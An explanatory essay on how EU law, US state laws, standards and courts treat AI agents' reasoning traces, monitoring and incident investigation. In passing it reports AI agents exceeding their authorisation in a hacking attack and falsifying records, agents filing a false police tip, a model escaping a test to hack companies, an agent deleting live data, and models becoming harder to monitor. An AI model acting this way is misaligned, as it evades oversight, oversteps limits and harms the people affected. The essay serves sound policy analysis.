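Since July, the AI Office alone has supervised most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would normally include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Under Article 75a, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also order the company to give access to a system and explain it, and to retain any data needed to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The power to order retention may be the most useful to an accident investigator, because a provider might otherwise delete its copy of a raw trace after 30 days. Companies that resist face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

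Responsibility is divided more awkwardly when one company builds an agent on another company's model. A national authority would then supervise the agent, while the Commission supervises the model. The national authority could examine the scaffold's log, but the raw traces might be on the servers of the model provider, which the Commission supervises. Officials can cooperate, but this takes time, and logs could expire in the meantime.

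Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access it can demand, which may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. The regulation doesn't mention reasoning traces by name, but a developer probably couldn't withhold them under these terms. An examiner who can modify the system's state could also alter a step in a trace and see whether the action changes, which is one of the tests that level 4 would need.

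The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This is meant to stop the developer from tailoring the model to their test cases, which Casper and colleagues feared could happen. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It might ask METR to explain why it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

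These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On paper, they give the Commission deeper access than METR had at OpenAI, but it is unclear how often the Commission will use them. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's main tool so far, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

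The Code of Practice is the only one of these instruments that explicitly mentions chains of thought. Its signatories commit to giving independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including any chains of thought. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, ones already assessed are exempt. This is close to what Davies and Bearman recommend, although the developer still has considerable say over what counts as adequate access. Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject, and note that it recognises that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect.

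### The American state laws

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share one definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

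Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the Hugging Face attack met this definition. They find the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. They are also unsure whether the attack involved deception, because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish a task. They object that a developer may have to investigate an incident to learn whether it must be reported, although the report is meant to start the investigation.

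Whether an agent deceived someone also depends partly on its reasons, so a developer may need reasoning traces to work out what the law requires. After Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, METR discovered that some of the agents had falsified records, which makes deception easier to show. METR could do this only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. A developer that keeps fewer records could more easily persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

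California's incident reports contain too little for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description.

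None of the three laws specifies what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation should follow an incident, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. In response to the governor's request for amendments to California's law, LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. That requirement would help investigators more than any change to the definition of an incident, and it would cover raw traces if "evidence" includes everything the model wrote.

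Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The law firm Akerman describes the approach as disclosures plus audits, with private firms rather than the state providing the expertise. The audits check whether a company follows its own safety policies, so an auditor has no commitments about traces to check unless the company has made some.

### Bills in Congress and international standards

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give federal officials more direct access. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could run its own evaluations and block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give officials leverage when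 they ask to see raw traces. The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies, in roughly the position that METR's team has at Anthropic, except that no company could ask them to leave.

International standards do more to organise information than to verify it. ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. It explains what each piece of information means and why it matters to different stakeholders. It is similar in aim to IEEE 7001, and a developer could use the two together. ISO's terms would describe what the developer discloses, and IEEE's levels would show how far the disclosure goes for each group. But a taxonomy has no pass mark, so a developer can't fail it, even if nobody knows the reasons for its agent's actions.

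Two other ISO documents described by Pustozerova and colleagues concern control rather than explanation. TS 8200 covers whether something outside an AI system can control it, and 42105 covers how people can oversee one. TS 8200 is deliberately not limited to human controllers, because people often can't observe or interpret critical changes inside an AI system in time to act. A second model that monitors an agent could therefore count as its controller, whereas transparency to another machine earns no credit under IEEE 7001.

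### What three developers disclose

Because there is so little law about traces, most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers' own reports. Davies and Bearman used their five indicators to rate what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same ratings.

| Indicator | All three companies | Main shortcoming | How well outsiders could verify it (out of 5) |
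|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw traces, plus architecture details | Partial | Access is limited and at the developer's discretion | 5 and 3 |
| Legibility | Partial | Each company defines it differently | 4 |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Nobody reports a full set of tests | 4 |
| Share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Partial | No shared scenarios | 3 |
| Gain from access to the trace | Full | Different tasks and measures | 2 |

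A "partial" rating usually means a company covered only one type of task or one method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for example, doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports, though its researchers have published on it elsewhere.

The only indicator that all three companies disclose in full, how much a monitor gains from reading traces, is also the one outsiders are least able to verify. An outsider would need the traces, the monitor and the test cases, but the companies mostly use private tests and set-ups. Readers of a system card have to take the figure on trust. They also can't compare it with a rival's, because the companies test different tasks under different conditions. Small differences between the verification scores mean little, but a gap between 2 and 5 is probably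 meaningful.

Davies and Bearman conclude from the audit that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because at least one developer has reported something on each. The evidence supports this only to a point, since for four of the five no company has yet reported fully. The gaps might exist only because nobody has asked firmly enough, or because full disclosure would require developers to give up something they care about.

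The companies do publish unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability, and Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra despite the criticism, and conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access. That second audit would be far more useful to a certifier than the first, because she could rerun the tests instead of reading about them.

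### Traces as evidence in court

A reasoning trace can matter in court even if nobody can show that it is faithful. Suppose the shop's owner sues the agent's vendor. During the case she learns that the same agent had written "this is the test database" before it deleted live data at two other customers in March, and that the vendor's monitor had flagged both traces. The vendor therefore had a warning, whatever caused the deletions. To prove this, she only needs to show that the traces are authentic and reached someone at the company.

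A trace is harder to use as proof of the cause. American federal judges have to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, they can consider whether the method has been tested, how often it gives wrong results and whether other specialists accept it. Pustozerova and colleagues list *Daubert* among the standards that evidence about an agent incident may have to meet.

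An expert who relies on the agent's trace to testify that it mistook the live database for a test copy should expect a question about the error rate. The tests of the shop's agent would give her a decent answer for refunds. For clearing the database, however, the traces mentioned only 34 of 100 planted factors, and the vendor's lawyer would tell the jury so. A court would therefore want much the same measurements as an assessor deciding on level 4.

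In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary also published draft Rule 707, which would apply a similar test when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert. If courts adopted it, a lawyer who presented an agent's trace without an expert would still have to address its reliability.

The vendor and the model's provider would hold most of what the owner needs, including the raw trace, the old model version and any test results. A court can order them to hand over documents, but it can't easily give her the computing power and expertise to replay an accident 200 times, and the provider may have retired the model by then. A regulator's investigation might not help her much either, because the AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. She would learn from its published decisions whether the company had broken the Act, but she might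 not get to see the traces behind them.

In criminal cases, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, and Congress may need to change it. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its trace that the user had authorised only the target server. That sentence would be strong evidence of a knowing trespass if a human hacker had written it, but a model's statement doesn't establish what any person intended, even if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Prosecutors would have to look at what the company's staff knew and allowed, and the trace would help them only if someone had read it.

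Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that AI should not become more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. Their examples include the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

Whether the shop's owner needs to know why the agent deleted the data depends on what she has to prove in court. If her contract makes the vendor pay for any data the agent deletes without permission, she can win with the scaffold's log and the database's records, without showing why the agent did it. But if she has to prove that the vendor was careless, she has to show what it should have done differently, and this can depend on the cause. She could blame the missing approval step whatever the cause,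 but she could blame the confusing database names only if they had misled the agent.

Winter's worry is strongest when the trace is missing. A court can punish a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but a developer hasn't destroyed evidence if its model never wrote any. Newer models such as Astra more often leave their traces empty or nearly empty. Developers could therefore be safer in court with models that are harder to monitor, which would be an unintended and harmful incentive.

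If an agent took a destructive action and its developer can't produce a trace, or has never measured whether such traces are informative, legislators could require courts to presume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer. This would be harsh on a company whose model didn't need to write anything down. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to developers who had advertised their agent as able to explain its reasons.
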